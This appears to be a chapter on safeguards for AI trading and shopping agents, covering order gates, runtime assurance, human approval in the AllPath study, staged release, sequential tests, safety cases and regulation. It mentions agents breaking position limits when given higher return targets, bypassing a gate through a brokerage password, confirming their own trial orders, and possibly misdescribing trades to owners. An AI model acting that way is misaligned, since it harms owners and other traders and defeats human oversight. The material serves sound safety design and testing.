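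A broker can test for such effects by adding copies of the agent to a simulated market until the market fails. It should give the copies the same news at the same time, mix in other models, and repeat the runs in a thin market. If the price collapses once agents make up a fifth of trading, the broker can vary the thresholds between agents, delay some orders at random, or cap the total that its agents sell in a minute. It would still have to guess how the rest of the market would behave, because it does not know which agents its competitors' customers use or what instructions those agents have.

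## Limits and approvals around a running agent

A broker can limit how much each of its agents can lose even if it cannot predict how a market will react to them. Aviation engineers take this approach, which they call runtime assurance, with systems they cannot fully test. A simple, thoroughly checked program monitors a complex one while it runs and takes over before the complex one does harm.

### Runtime assurance in aircraft

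*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a rescue from May 2016. A student pilot in an F-16 passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A cockpit alarm sounded and the instructor radioed three times from another aircraft, but the pilot was unconscious and could not respond. An automatic system, Auto GCAS, then rolled the wings level and pulled the jet up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system has saved 12 pilots since September 2014, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* puts the number at 13.

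The design has three parts. The primary controller does the flying, and it can be a human or a neural network that nobody has proved safe. The monitor checks each command. The backup controller performs a simple manoeuvre that engineers have verified in advance. If $u$ is the primary controller's command and $u_b$ is the backup's, the aircraft receives

$$u_{\text{act}} = \begin{cases} u & \text{if the backup could still prevent an accident afterwards,} \\ u_b & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

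The monitor has to act while the backup can still work. No brake can keep a car from crashing when it is two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour. If $v$ is the car's speed, $b$ its maximum deceleration and $d$ the distance to the wall, the car is safe only while $v^2/2b \le d$.

The guarantee does not depend on the primary controller, so engineers can replace that controller without proving everything again. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) provides for such upgrades after certification. This suits language-model agents, because a proof about the monitor still holds when the model is replaced, whereas the count of failure-free orders must restart.

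Users abandon a monitor that interferes too often. The designers of Auto GCAS, an automatic ground collision avoidance system for aircraft, ranked "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and preventing collisions third. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. Based on the results, the designers decided that the system should step in only when less than 1.5 seconds remained. One pilot expected colleagues to switch the system off after a single false intervention.

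### A fallback for an agent that holds positions

A trading agent has several possible fallbacks, and each can make matters worse. A car, by contrast, can stop, and a fixed-wing aircraft can circle at a safe height.

| Fallback | When it fails |
|---|---|
| Send no new orders | A position becomes riskier by itself, for example when an option expires |
| Cancel all unfilled orders | One of them was meant to protect an existing position |
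| Sell everything | The price has just collapsed, or thousands of other agents are selling too |
| Ask the owner | The owner is asleep and the decision cannot wait |

The closest equivalent to circling is an account that can safely be left alone. If the gate limits the example agent to fully paid shares and option spreads with a bounded loss, sending no new orders is a safe fallback on most days.

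It isn't safe on the day a spread expires. Suppose the agent holds the earlier put spread ($100 put sold, $95 put bought, $1 net credit per share) and the share closes at $97. The holder of the $100 put exercises it, so the account must buy 100 shares for $10,000. The $95 put expires worthless. If the share opens at $80 on Monday, the account has lost

$$(100 - 80 - 1) \times 100 = \$1{,}900,$$

although the spread was supposed to lose at most $400. The fallback therefore has to include closing spreads before they expire.

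Ordinary limits can also hinder an exit. If the agent wants to sell those 100 shares at $97, the $2,000 cap forces it to split the sale into five orders of 20 shares, its full daily allowance. If it has already placed an order that day, it cannot sell all 100. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) addresses a similar problem in cars by checking whether a command leaves enough budget to complete the mission. A trading agent's daily order count is such a budget.

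The simplest solution is to exempt orders that reduce risk. *AllPath* (Zhang, 2026) describes a trading agent whose order gate never blocks an order to close an option position because of its value, since "a gate that can trap the operator in a position is itself a hazard". The daily limit on the number of trades still applies to these orders, so an agent that reaches the limit could be unable to close a position that day.

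### One order through the gate

The monitor for a trading agent is an order gate, ordinary code between the model and the broker that every order has to pass through. Suppose the example agent opened the spread this morning as its first order of the day. In the afternoon it decides the $95 put is a waste of money and tries to sell it for $0.60 per share.

| Check | Limit | This order | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
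| Order size | $2,000 | $60 | Pass |
| Daily count | 5 orders | Second order | Pass |
| Exposure to the company's shares | $4,000 | $0 | Pass |
| Maximum loss on options | $1,000 | $9,840 after the sale | Fail |
| Price | Within 5 percent of a quote under five seconds old | At the quoted price, two seconds old | Pass |

The gate blocks the order because it would leave the $100 put uncovered, with only $1.60 per share in premiums to offset a loss. None of the other four checks detects this.

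This order also shows why a gate should not exempt every closing order from the loss check. The agent is selling something it owns, so this one would pass. AllPath avoids the problem because its agent can only buy options and sell ones it already owns, and closing a bought option cannot create a new obligation. A gate for spreads has to calculate how each order affects the account. It can waive the size cap and the daily count for an order that lowers the maximum loss or the exposure without raising the other. The price check should still apply, perhaps with a wider band during a crash, because an exit at a mistyped price can also be expensive.

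The gate must also process orders one at a time, so that each check accounts for earlier orders. In a review before launch, AllPath's developers found a timing flaw that could have executed the same order twice.

A broker that handles the two options in a spread separately may sell one before it has bought the other. Wang and Saxena recommend checking the possible loss on each option as well as on the whole order. Sending both options to the exchange as one order avoids the gap between the two trades, if the broker supports it.

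### What a gate can guarantee

An invariant is a condition that holds before and after every action. Let $L$ be the most the account can lose on its options on one stock. If $L$ starts at or below $1,000, and the gate passes an order only if $L$ would stay at or below $1,000 after a full or partial fill, then no sequence of orders can break the limit. This holds however the model behaves, including when it misreads its instructions or acts on false information.

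Price changes do not affect $L$, which already assumes the worst possible share price. They do affect exposure, so the gate can guarantee only that no purchase takes exposure over $4,000. For each limit, a tester should therefore ask what can change the limited quantity besides the orders the gate checks. $L$ can change when an option expires, or when the agent sends an order by a different route, which is possible if it can read the password to the brokerage account.

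A gate also cannot check the reason for an order. If the owner asks for shares in one company and the agent buys $1,500 of another with a similar name, every number is within its limit. A series of small orders can mislead other traders even if each one would pass the gate. The gate cannot check whether the agent has described its trades honestly to the owner.

A gate can also miss losses spread over several accounts. An owner with agents at three brokers can have $12,000 in one company while each gate counts only $4,000.

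Small losses can also add up. If poor prices and fees cost the agent half a percent of each $2,000 order, it loses $10 an order, or $12,500 over a year of 1,250 orders. That is more than half the account, even though every order was within the limits. A cap on the total loss since the account's peak would stop this, but enforcing it requires records from before the current day.

Dantas and colleagues found the same limitation in research on agents generally. They consider run-time monitoring the most mature way to enforce safety rules, but its guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences. In one study of household agents, monitoring reduced unsafe actions by about 65 percent. An invariant on the maximum loss can do better because code can calculate that number exactly.

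### Knight Capital and the market-access rule

On 1 August 2012, a software error at the US broker Knight Capital produced more than four million unintended trades in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. No language model was involved, but the case shows that a broker can have many controls and still fail to stop unintended trades if none of the controls is in the right place.

According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a Knight technician failed to install new code on one of the eight servers that sent the firm's orders to exchanges, and nobody checked. That server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function used to count the shares it had bought and stop when an order was complete, but in 2005 Knight had moved the counter elsewhere in the software without retesting the function. The new code reused the setting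 that had once switched the old function on, so when 212 customer orders with that setting reached the missed server, it kept sending orders to the market long after it had filled them.

The firm had several chances to stop the loss:

- An internal system sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them.
- Knight checked orders before they reached the faulty servers but had no adequate check afterwards. A comparison of orders going in with orders coming out would have revealed the problem.
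- The mistaken trades collected in an account with a $2 million position limit, but no code enforced the limit.
- Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen. It did not display the limits or raise an alarm, and it ran late when trading was heavy.

The staff then tried to repair the system while it was still trading by removing the new code from the seven servers that worked. This activated the old function on those servers too. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold short about $3.15 billion in 74 others.

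The SEC's market-access rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), already required better controls. It covers brokers with access to an exchange and requires controls designed to reject orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, have an unreasonable price or size, or look like duplicates. The broker must keep direct and exclusive control of these financial checks, review the whole system at least once a year and have its chief executive certify it. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule, which Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

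Knight had reviewed its controls the year before, but it mostly listed the existing ones and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the order servers failed. In October 2011 it had also lost nearly $7.5 million by sending out live quotes based on test data, and it fixed only that particular fault. A tester can avoid this mistake by replacing the example agent with a program that sends random or endless orders and checking that the account stays within its limits.

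The rule only partly protects owners of trading agents, because its financial checks limit the broker's exposure, and the example agent mostly risks money that its owner has already deposited. An agent that puts the whole $20,000 into one stock poses no credit risk to the broker. The $4,000 limit therefore has to come from the owner or from a broker that chooses to offer one.

### Limits on shopping agents

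The payment company can enforce much of the limit and approval process for a shopping agent. Google published one design for this, the Agent Payments Protocol, in September 2025. It uses mandates, digital statements that record what the user has authorised. The user signs them cryptographically so that later changes can be detected.

If the user is present, they sign the exact basket and price. If the agent will buy something later, the user signs conditions in advance, such as running shoes for at most $150 by Friday. The shop and the payment company can then check the purchase against the signed mandate without trusting the agent's account of what the user said.

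Card networks can also limit the agent. Visa and Mastercard announced programmes in April 2025 that give an agent a substitute for the card number, called a token. The customer can restrict or cancel the token and keep the card. Stripe's Link wallet issues a stricter, single-use card for an approved purchase, so a second charge fails even if the agent goes through the checkout twice.

These limits suit the shopping agent's caps of $150 per purchase and $400 a month, because payment companies see the amount, the shop and the time. They cannot see whether the shoes are the right size. A signature proves only that the user agreed to the mandate, even if the mandate was vague. Monthly caps have the same weakness as exposure limits at several brokers, because if the agent can use cards from two companies, each company sees only part of the spending.

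### Safeguards in 26 options agents

Wang and Saxena's autumn 2026 survey of options-trading agents shows how often such limits exist in practice. It covers eight broker interfaces for agents, 16 open-source projects and two academic systems. Four of the 26 only give advice, and the other 22 can place orders.

| Finding | Systems |
|---|---|
| Can trade without a mandatory human step | 17 of 26 |
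| Can reach an unbounded loss | 13 of 26 |
| Enforce a limit outside the model before each order | 10 of 22 |
| Have monitoring and a switch to stop all trading | 5 of 22 |
| Calculate and enforce a maximum loss beforehand | 4 of 22 |
| Check market data against an independent source | 0 of 26 |

Wang and Saxena counted a safeguard only if code, configuration or the broker's policy enforced it. They excluded instructions in the prompt because a model may not follow them.

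The limits were rarest in the systems with the most users. Three of the eight broker interfaces and one of the seven more popular open-source projects enforced a limit outside the model. Six of the seven less popular projects that could trade also did, but Wang and Saxena chose those projects partly for their varied designs, so that figure does not describe less popular projects in general. The two best-guarded systems had zero and three stars on the code-sharing site GitHub.

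A limit also has to apply to the right quantity. Four of the 13 systems that could reach an unbounded loss could do so even though they capped order size. None of the 26 systems had complete rules for option expiry or early exercise, the case that turned a $400 risk into a $1,900 loss above.

Some safeguards do little. Webull's software contains checks on order value and quantity, but the code for options orders never calls them. The broker tastytrade requires a trial run before each order, but the agent can request the trial and then confirm the order itself. The trial may catch a mistake, but no one else checks the decision. A tester can find both faults by sending an oversized order on a paper account.

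A broker's policy can matter more than the agent's design. Alpaca rejects uncovered options for every customer, so even a carelessly written agent cannot incur an unbounded loss there, though the same code could at another broker. Wang and Saxena estimate that a separate permission level for agents, without uncovered options, would prevent unbounded losses through the six broker interfaces that allow them.

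These counts describe what brokers and developers document. A running system may have extra safeguards, or some of the documented ones may be switched off. One person did the initial scoring, and language models helped with later systems and checks, so borderline scores could be wrong. Wang and Saxena found no public report of a loss caused by an autonomous options agent.

### AllPath, with and without approval

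AllPath is a rare comparison of the same trading agent with and without human approval. Zhang ran the agent on a paper account from August 2026. Ordinary code checks prices every 15 to 60 minutes and applies the trading rules. Each night, a language model reviews the day and may propose changes to those rules.

Before a change takes effect, code checks that nobody has edited the strategy since the model read it, that the version number has gone up, and that the change affects only the strategy's reasoning and trading rules. The model cannot switch off a strategy's monitoring or give itself more authority to trade.

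| | Human approval | No prior approval |
|---|---|---|
| Period in 2026 | 11–27 August | 27 August–2 October |
| Changes from the nightly review | 6 | 56 |
| Rejected by code | 0 | 0 |
| Rejected by the human beforehand | 2 | None possible |
| Time until a decision or change | 8.8 hours (median) | About 2 minutes |

The human approved four changes in the first period, one of which corrected a serious mistake in units. A strategy limited a holding to "less than 12", meaning 12 percent of the portfolio, but the software expressed holdings as fractions, so the limit should have been 0.12. The holding could never reach 12, so the limit had no effect. The nightly review found the error, which shows that a model can be useful for checking a system even if it should not make the final decision.

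Both rejected changes were proposals to buy shares after a price rise. The agent argued that the higher price was a new support level, while the operator believed that semiconductor shares move in cycles and preferred to wait. The proposals broke no coded rule, and it is not clear that the operator was right about the market, so the vetoes show a difference of opinion more than a human catching a failure.

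For the next five weeks, changes from the nightly review took effect without approval. The agent added 19 rules, and the operator later removed 11 of them, typically after eight days. Zhang concludes that the operator was now reviewing changes after they took effect. But four of the 11 removals were of one rule that the agent had added to four strategies in one night. The operator may also have removed some rules for reasons unrelated to their quality.

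The absence of rejections by code is weak evidence of how careful the agent was. Code had already checked each proposal when the agent submitted it, and Zhang's count covers only those that reached the final check. By the rule of three, zero rejections in 56 changes is also consistent with a true rejection rate of up to about 5 percent. The checks dealt with form, so a badly chosen rule could pass them if it was well formed.

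The most worrying incidents did not involve the agent's judgement. Four strategies that the operator thought were live remained marked as drafts for days, although every page displayed the strategies as normal. The software did not monitor drafts, so their stop-loss rules, which sell a holding after a set fall in price, could not trigger. In another case, AllPath recorded an order as sent when the broker's system replied without an order number. This happened five times, and each time it used up a rule that could trigger only once, although no trade had taken place.

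The operator found both problems by hand. A gate could not have caught them, because it checks orders and the expected orders were never placed. A tester needs a separate check that expected actions occur, for example by moving a simulated price below each stop-loss and confirming that a sale follows. AllPath now also displays a "not monitored" label on inactive strategies.

The evidence comes from one system over seven and a half weeks, and its only human reviewer was also an author of the study. The paper account held no real money, so the operator may have been less vigilant than someone whose savings were at risk. Of the 56 changes, 24 applied to a second account that only mirrored the operator's real holdings and placed no orders. The periods also came one after the other in different markets. Zhang therefore does not claim that either arrangement was safer. A limit on total loss would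 have restored human approval, but it never triggered and remains untested.

### What human approval costs

The first drawback of requiring approval is delay. Waiting overnight matters little for a change to a long-term strategy, but AllPath's median wait of 8.8 hours is longer than the 6.5-hour trading day. An owner who has to approve every stop-loss sale may do so only after the price fall that the sale was meant to limit. AllPath therefore lets some exits run automatically within fixed limits.

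Approval requests also take up the owner's attention. The example agent can send its owner 1,250 requests a year. If one order in a thousand is bad, the owner will see about one bad request a year among more than a thousand good ones. If the owner catches four out of five bad requests, the chance that at least one bad order gets through in a year falls from 71 to 22 percent. Meta's executives expect people who face constant requests to begin approving them by reflex, and an owner who does so may catch almost none of the bad ones.

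AllPath's operator approved 11 of the 12 stock orders that came up for review, but a high approval rate could mean either that the orders were good or that the review was superficial. A broker could test how carefully an owner reviews orders by occasionally showing the owner a deliberately bad order that the gate will block anyway, and counting how often the owner approves it. The owner would have to agree to this in advance, and too many tests would add to the owner's fatigue.

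Even an attentive owner cannot check every figure by eye. Wang and Saxena give the example of implied volatility, a measure of expected price swings that traders derive from option prices with a mathematical model. An agent may justify a trade by saying that this measure is unusually high, and the owner cannot check that claim on a price chart. The owner can also easily overlook that half of a spread is missing, because the order still looks like a routine sale that brings in money. Three of the 26 systems in the survey require approval for every order in all configurations, and all three can still reach an unbounded loss.

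The approval screen can make some of these errors visible. AllPath shows the current price beside the price that triggered the order, and warns if the market is closed. When someone reviews a change to a strategy, the software compares it with the current version, since another change may have been made in the meantime. For options, Wang and Saxena recommend that the broker calculate the maximum loss and display it on a screen that the agent cannot alter. Most people can judge a loss stated in dollars, such as "This trade could lose $9,840." The owner's approval should apply only to the exact order on that screen.

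Owners can review each approval request more carefully when there are fewer of them. The gate can automatically block orders that break a fixed limit and pass routine purchases and exits. The owner then reviews only decisions that depend on their wishes or can't be undone, such as a first trade in options or a transfer to a stranger. A rule requiring approval for any transfer worth more than $500 at the current market price would have stopped Lobstar Wilde's quarter-million-dollar gift until the agent's owner had seen the amount.

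## Release in stages, the safety case and the regulators

Even with a working order gate, the owner has to decide how much money to let the agent handle, and when. Engineers usually expand a system's authority in stages so that early mistakes do little damage.

### Four stages for the example agent

Companies that develop self-driving cars often begin with shadow mode, in which a person drives while the software receives the same sensor data and records what it would have done. The example agent can start the same way. It reads the owner's real account data and live prices and writes up to five orders a day, but the surrounding code records the orders without placing them.

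| Stage | What the agent may do | Evidence needed to advance | Trigger for going back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Propose orders that nobody sends | 20 trading days without a proposal outside the operating domain; the agent stops or asks after every planted fault | Any proposal that would leave an option uncovered |
| Paper account | Trade simulated money under the full limits, including option spreads | A passed sequential test (at least 75 trading days); several spreads closed before expiry | An alarm from the monthly test |
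| Small live account | Trade $2,000 in shares only, at most $200 per order, with the owner's approval | 60 trading days in which the agent's record of its holdings matches the broker's every evening; a rehearsed shutdown | A mismatch that nobody can explain |
| Wider authority | Trade shares with the full $20,000, then spreads, then place routine orders without approval | A new sequential test before each step | A monthly alarm, or any harmful order that the gate let through |

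The thresholds are judgements, and a more cautious owner could double them.

Shadow mode misses failures that take two steps, because the agent's proposed orders aren't executed. If the agent proposes a spread in the morning, the real account won't hold one in the afternoon, so the agent can't make the mistake of selling the protective option. The paper account keeps the results of the agent's orders, so that failure can first appear there. The small live account excludes options because even one spread would put too much of it at risk.

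Moving an agent back a stage requires a plan for its open positions. An agent that loses its trading permission on Thursday may still hold a spread that expires on Friday, so the agent's owner should decide beforehand who will close the position.

The first three stages take at least 155 trading days, or more than seven months. Developers now replace their models faster than that, so the owner may have to choose between an old model with a track record and a new one without one.

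### A test that allows daily checks

Anyone who runs a paper account will check the results every evening and will be tempted to end the trial when they look good. Ending it for that reason invalidates most statistical tests. A standard test at the 5 percent level has a 5 percent chance of a false positive only if the analyst looks at the results once. If the analyst looks 20 times as the data come in and stops at the first significant result, the chance rises to about 25 percent.

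Sequential tests allow for repeated checks. During the Second World War, Abraham Wald developed the best-known early version to inspect military supplies. The version below is easiest to understand as a bet against the claim that the agent is unsafe.

Suppose the owner tolerates at most one order in 100 that the gate has to block, and hopes for one in 500. Call these rates $p_0 = 0.01$ and $q = 0.002$. The tester starts with an imaginary dollar and multiplies it after every order:

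$$m = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1-q}{1-p_0} = \dfrac{0.998}{0.99} \approx 1.008 & \text{if the gate passes the order,} \\[2ex] \dfrac{q}{p_0} = 0.2 & \text{if the gate blocks it.} \end{cases}$$

If the true rate is exactly one in 100, the bet is fair, because the average multiplier is $0.99 \times 0.998/0.99 + 0.01 \times 0.2 = 1$. If the true rate is higher, the bet loses money on average. In either case, by a theorem that Jean Ville published in 1939, the chance that one dollar ever grows to $20 is at most one in 20, even if the betting never stops. The tester can therefore check the balance every evening and promote the agent on the day it reaches $20. An agent whose true rate is one in 100 or worse has at most a 5 percent chance of being promoted this way.

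With no blocked orders, the balance reaches $20 after 373 orders, or 75 trading days. Each blocked order cuts the balance by four-fifths, which takes about 200 more orders to make up. Even an agent that meets the hoped-for rate has only a 47 percent chance of completing 373 orders without a block. A fixed-length test that allows no blocks would need 299 orders, so being able to continue after a block adds about 15 trading days.

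A second bet can detect deterioration. It pays out when the rate of blocked orders is nearer to one in 20 than to one in 100. Each blocked order multiplies the balance by 5, and each passed order multiplies it by 0.96. The balance restarts at one dollar each month, and an alarm is raised if it reaches $20. This happens if the gate blocks two of the first seven orders or three of the first 47. If the true rate is no worse than one in 100, the chance of a false alarm in any given month is at most 5 percent.

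The bets don't require orders to be independent, but a trial in a quiet market still can't show how the agent would behave in a crisis. A balance of $20 is evidence that the rate was below one in 100 for at least part of the trial. If the trial included a calm spring, the rate may have been that low only then. The test counts blocked orders because they are common enough to measure, but it doesn't directly measure harmful orders that the gate cannot recognise.

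### What a change of model, prompt or tool undoes

All this evidence concerns one combination of model, prompts, memory, tools and code. When one part changes, some of the evidence remains valid, and the tester has to collect the rest again.

| Change | What remains valid | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Proofs about the gate; checks of the simulator | Everything that depends on the agent's decisions, starting in shadow mode |
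| New prompt or return target | The same | The search for failures, the pressure tests and the sequential test, again from one dollar |
| Changed tool | Tests that do not use the tool | Fault injection for that tool; a check of its units and error messages; a week on paper |
| Changed gate | The record of orders the agent proposed | The proof; a run with random orders; a replay of every recorded order |

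A new return target belongs in the table because Ling and colleagues found that a higher target can make an agent break its position limits even when the software hasn't changed.

Test evidence from an old version can sometimes still be used if the new version is compared with it directly. If the two versions decide differently in at most a share $d$ of situations, the new version's failure rate can be at most $d$ higher. Suppose a developer rewrites the code that reads price quotes, replays 1,000 recorded situations, and gets the same output each time. By the rule of three, the two versions differ in at most about 0.3 percent of such situations, so an old failure rate of 0.1 percent could have risen to at most about 0.4 percent. Kraishan found that even two runs of the *same* language model often differ, so the method is useless for a new language model.

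The owner of an agent may not know that its underlying model has changed. Anderson (2026), a securities lawyer, points out that a system a firm evaluated six months ago may behave differently after such a change, although employees still use the same interface. The simplest protection is to use a dated version of the model that the provider promises not to alter. FINRA's *GenAI*, a chapter of its 2026 oversight report, suggests that brokers track which model version they used and when. If the provider offers no fixed versions, the surrounding code can test the model on the same 50 stored situations each morning and halt trading if the mix of decisions shifts.

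Memory is harder to control. An agent that keeps notes about its owner and its past trades changes slightly every day, and no release process covers those changes. A tester can save a copy of the memory each month and rerun the main tests with it.

### The safety case in the UN driving rules

A safety case is meant to explain why an agent is safe enough to release, which test results alone do not do. It states claims, gives an argument for each, and backs the argument with evidence. If the claim is that a trading account can never lose more than $1,000 on options on one company's shares, the argument might be that every order passes through a gate that enforces this limit. The evidence would be a proof that the gate's code enforces the limit and a test showing that the agent has no other route to the broker. Without the test, the proof could be correct and the account could still lose more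 than $1,000, because the agent might send orders that bypass the gate.

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for self-driving cars. The rules rely heavily on safety cases and come in two parallel texts with the same technical basis. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), one text binds the countries that apply it, such as EU members and Japan, and these countries recognise one another's approvals. The other is a template that the United States, China and others may adopt or ignore. The United States will almost certainly not copy it into law, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

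The binding UN regulation on driverless vehicles, now numbered Regulation 185, can take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July. They have six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than one-fifth of them do. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News expected the rules to enter into force within about a month, which was wrong for the binding text.

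The rules place four main duties on a manufacturer. The first is to run a safety management system, a documented way of finding hazards, assigning responsibility and controlling changes throughout the vehicle's life. Auditors examine the company as well as the car. Such an audit might have helped Knight Capital, where nobody checked that the new code was on every server.

Manufacturers must also test by simulation, on tracks and on roads. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, notes that no single method is sufficient. The manufacturer has to show that its simulator is credible, and the authority may run its own tests. The January draft even covered the qualifications of individual staff working on simulation tools, according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a carmakers' lobby group that considers this excessive. For a broker, showing that the simulator is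 credible would be the hardest of the four duties, because a market has no test track to check it against.

The safety case comes third. Under the January draft, it describes the system, explains how the design keeps it safe, and argues for the claims. An independent reviewer examines it before the authority does. Tests alone cannot replace the argument because many requirements are general. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) contrasts two kinds of rule in an earlier UN regulation on lane keeping. A required following distance gives a pass or fail in every test, but "soft" requirements have no metric, so the manufacturer has to show how the car responds in relevant scenarios and argue that the response is good enough.

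After release, the manufacturer must monitor its cars, report serious events and keep a recorder in each vehicle for safety-related data. The draft distinguished "critical" from "significant" occurrences, and the Alliance complained that the threshold for injuries was so low that a trip to the pharmacy for a bandage might count. Consumer Reports (2026) wanted reports to include the distance driven, because a count of crashes means little without it. A broker would likewise have to decide whether a blocked order is an incident, and would need to report the number of orders along with the number of wrong trades, because 40 wrong trades in 10,000 orders is a much higher error rate than 40 in 10 million.

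### How much a safety case can prove

The rules require a car to be free from unreasonable risk and to drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", but they set no maximum crash rate. Draft guidance, as summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, leaves manufacturers to explain how they apply this standard and treats no approach as presumptively better than another. The Alliance objects that nobody can measure a competent and careful driver. It also warns that a duty to cover all "reasonably foreseeable" situations, with no number specified, makes testing endless.

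Consumer Reports agrees that the comparison needs objective criteria, but fears that without independent assessment, a safety case becomes a form that the manufacturer fills in to approve itself. The Alliance replies that no country has the staff to assess safety cases in the depth the draft proposes, and that reviewers inside the company should count as independent if they have enough organisational distance. It also asks who is liable if a reviewer approves a car that later proves unsafe.

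The Alliance is probably right that reviewers are scarce, but that is a reason to train more of them, not to let companies judge their own arguments. The person who writes a safety case wants the product released and will find supporting evidence more easily than gaps. An outsider would need much less time to find the weakest step in the argument than to approve all of it.

Driving has open problems too, including how large a change to a system voids its approval. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the drafting group has put system updates and their thresholds on a list for later work. In October the European Commission proposed that manufacturers prepare an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet. Waymo needed such a plan during the San Francisco power cut, and a broker running 100,000 copies of one agent would also need one.

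An older standard, UL 4600, also centres on the safety case. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* explains that the claims in a safety case cover the vehicle, the infrastructure and the company's processes, including its safety culture. UL 4600 also calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show after release whether a claim still holds. Such indicators suit trading agents well. The monthly bet above is one, because an alarm means the owner should no longer believe the claim about blocked orders.

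### A draft safety case for the example agent

The top claim might be that, within its operating domain, the agent will not cause losses beyond those its owner has accepted. This claim depends on narrower ones, and the last column shows how well current methods can support each of them.

| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Supportable today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options on one share cannot cost more than $1,000 | The gate checks the maximum loss before each order, and code closes spreads before they expire | Proof of the gate; runs with random orders; a check that no other route to the broker exists | Yes, unless trading halts before a spread can be closed |
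| The gate blocks fewer than one order in 100 | The agent keeps to its limits by itself | Sequential test | Yes, for markets like those in the trial |
| Stale quotes and lost replies do not lead to a breach | The gate and the agent both check for them | Fault injection; adaptive stress testing | Partly, for faults that someone can simulate |
| The agent does what the owner meant | It asks when an instruction is ambiguous | Planted ambiguities; human review of a sample | Partly |
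| A higher return target does not make it break rules | It reports that the target is out of reach | Runs with a rising target and a control group | Partly, for the targets tried |
| Costly errors inside the limits occur less than once in 100,000 orders | None of the earlier tests found one | Clean orders; rare-event estimates | No |
| Many copies of the agent do not disturb the market | Copies sell at different thresholds | Simulated markets | No |

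The claim about costly errors shows why the argument in a safety case deserves as much attention as the evidence. Finding no such error in 1,000 orders supports a claim that the rate is below about one in 330. A safety case that used this result to claim a rate below one in 100,000 would be claiming about 300 times more than the test supports, however carefully the tester had counted.

The owner can also make the top claim easier to support by accepting more risk. Someone who deposits $20,000 and can afford to lose all of it needs very few of the claims in this table, provided that the agent cannot borrow or take on unlimited obligations. Someone whose rent depends on the account needs the claim about costly errors, which no current method can support, and should not hand the account to an agent yet. Neither owner needs the claim in the last row for their own protection, but it matters to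 everyone else who trades in the market, so it makes little sense to leave it to individual owners.

### What finance already demands

Since 2018, Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589 has required investment firms that trade by algorithm to release their algorithms in stages. Before a firm deploys or substantially updates an algorithm, it must test that the algorithm does not behave in unintended ways, does not contribute to disorderly trading, and keeps working under stress. It must run these tests in an environment separate from live trading. When the algorithm first goes live, the firm must set limits on the number of instruments, the size and number of orders, the positions and the venues.

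After release, the firm must also be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders at once, generate alerts within five seconds of a relevant event, and review its systems every year. As part of the review, it tests whether the systems can handle twice the highest number of messages from the past six months.

Much of this applies directly to language-model agents, and the rule about substantial updates could cover every model change a firm makes. But the regulation predates these agents, and it does not specify how many runs to make when the same input can produce different orders, or whether a new prompt is a substantial update. It also binds only investment firms, so a private owner who connects an agent to an ordinary brokerage account has none of these duties.

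US brokers have a general duty to supervise. In its December 2025 report, FINRA stresses that its rules apply regardless of the technology, so a broker that uses an agent still needs a reasonably designed supervisory system. The report recommends robust testing for privacy, integrity, reliability and accuracy, and logging prompts and outputs. The risks it lists for agents include acting beyond the user's intended authority and reasoning in ways that nobody can trace afterwards.

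*Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a January 2026 post by FINRA executive Ruppert, reports observations from conversations with brokers. It lists trade execution agents among six types that the industry was beginning to explore, and states that it creates no new requirements. A US broker could follow all of FINRA's suggestions and still have no maximum failure rate to meet and no required sequence of release stages. The market-access rule is stricter, but mainly protects the broker and the market from runaway orders.

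Anderson makes a distinction that could help decide how much testing an agent needs. If a customer tells a system to buy a set number of shares at a set price, the language model is only a more convenient order form. If the customer tells it to develop and carry out a strategy based on overnight news, the system has investment discretion, and the law on advice and fiduciary duty may apply. The example agent has this discretion.

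The most recent official position on shopping agents is a joint statement published in autumn 2026 by the four UK regulators responsible for competition, finance, data protection and communications. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026), the regulators welcome agents that buy things for people but warn of fraud, unexpected data sharing and misleading recommendations. They say businesses should consider how a customer gives an agent permission, who is responsible for mistakes, and how customers can put things right. They said they would use existing consumer and data protection law, and issued no new rules.

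A follow-up report cites a survey in which 66 percent of consumers trusted AI to compare prices, but only 11 percent trusted it to place an order. In another survey, 60 percent said they would abandon a shopping agent after one mistake. People often don't do what they tell surveys they will, but if even half of that 60 percent did, a shop would have a commercial reason to test for the first bad purchase.

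### Who pays for an agent's mistake

US brokers' terms place responsibility on the customer. Finder reports that Robinhood's customers assume all risk for trades by the agents they connect, and that the company says it does not control, supervise or audit those agents. Public makes its customers solely responsible for judging whether a strategy suits them. Coinbase's separate adviser product is registered with the SEC and has a fiduciary duty to its customers, but they still take full responsibility for their trading. The insurance that protects US brokerage accounts pays when a broker fails and assets go missing, but does not cover losses from an agent buying the wrong share.

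There are good reasons for this arrangement. The customer chooses the agent, writes the instructions and decides whether to approve each trade. If brokers had to refund losses, a customer could tell an agent to gamble, then keep any winnings and call any loss a malfunction. A broker that only receives orders from someone else's software also cannot see the customer's instructions.

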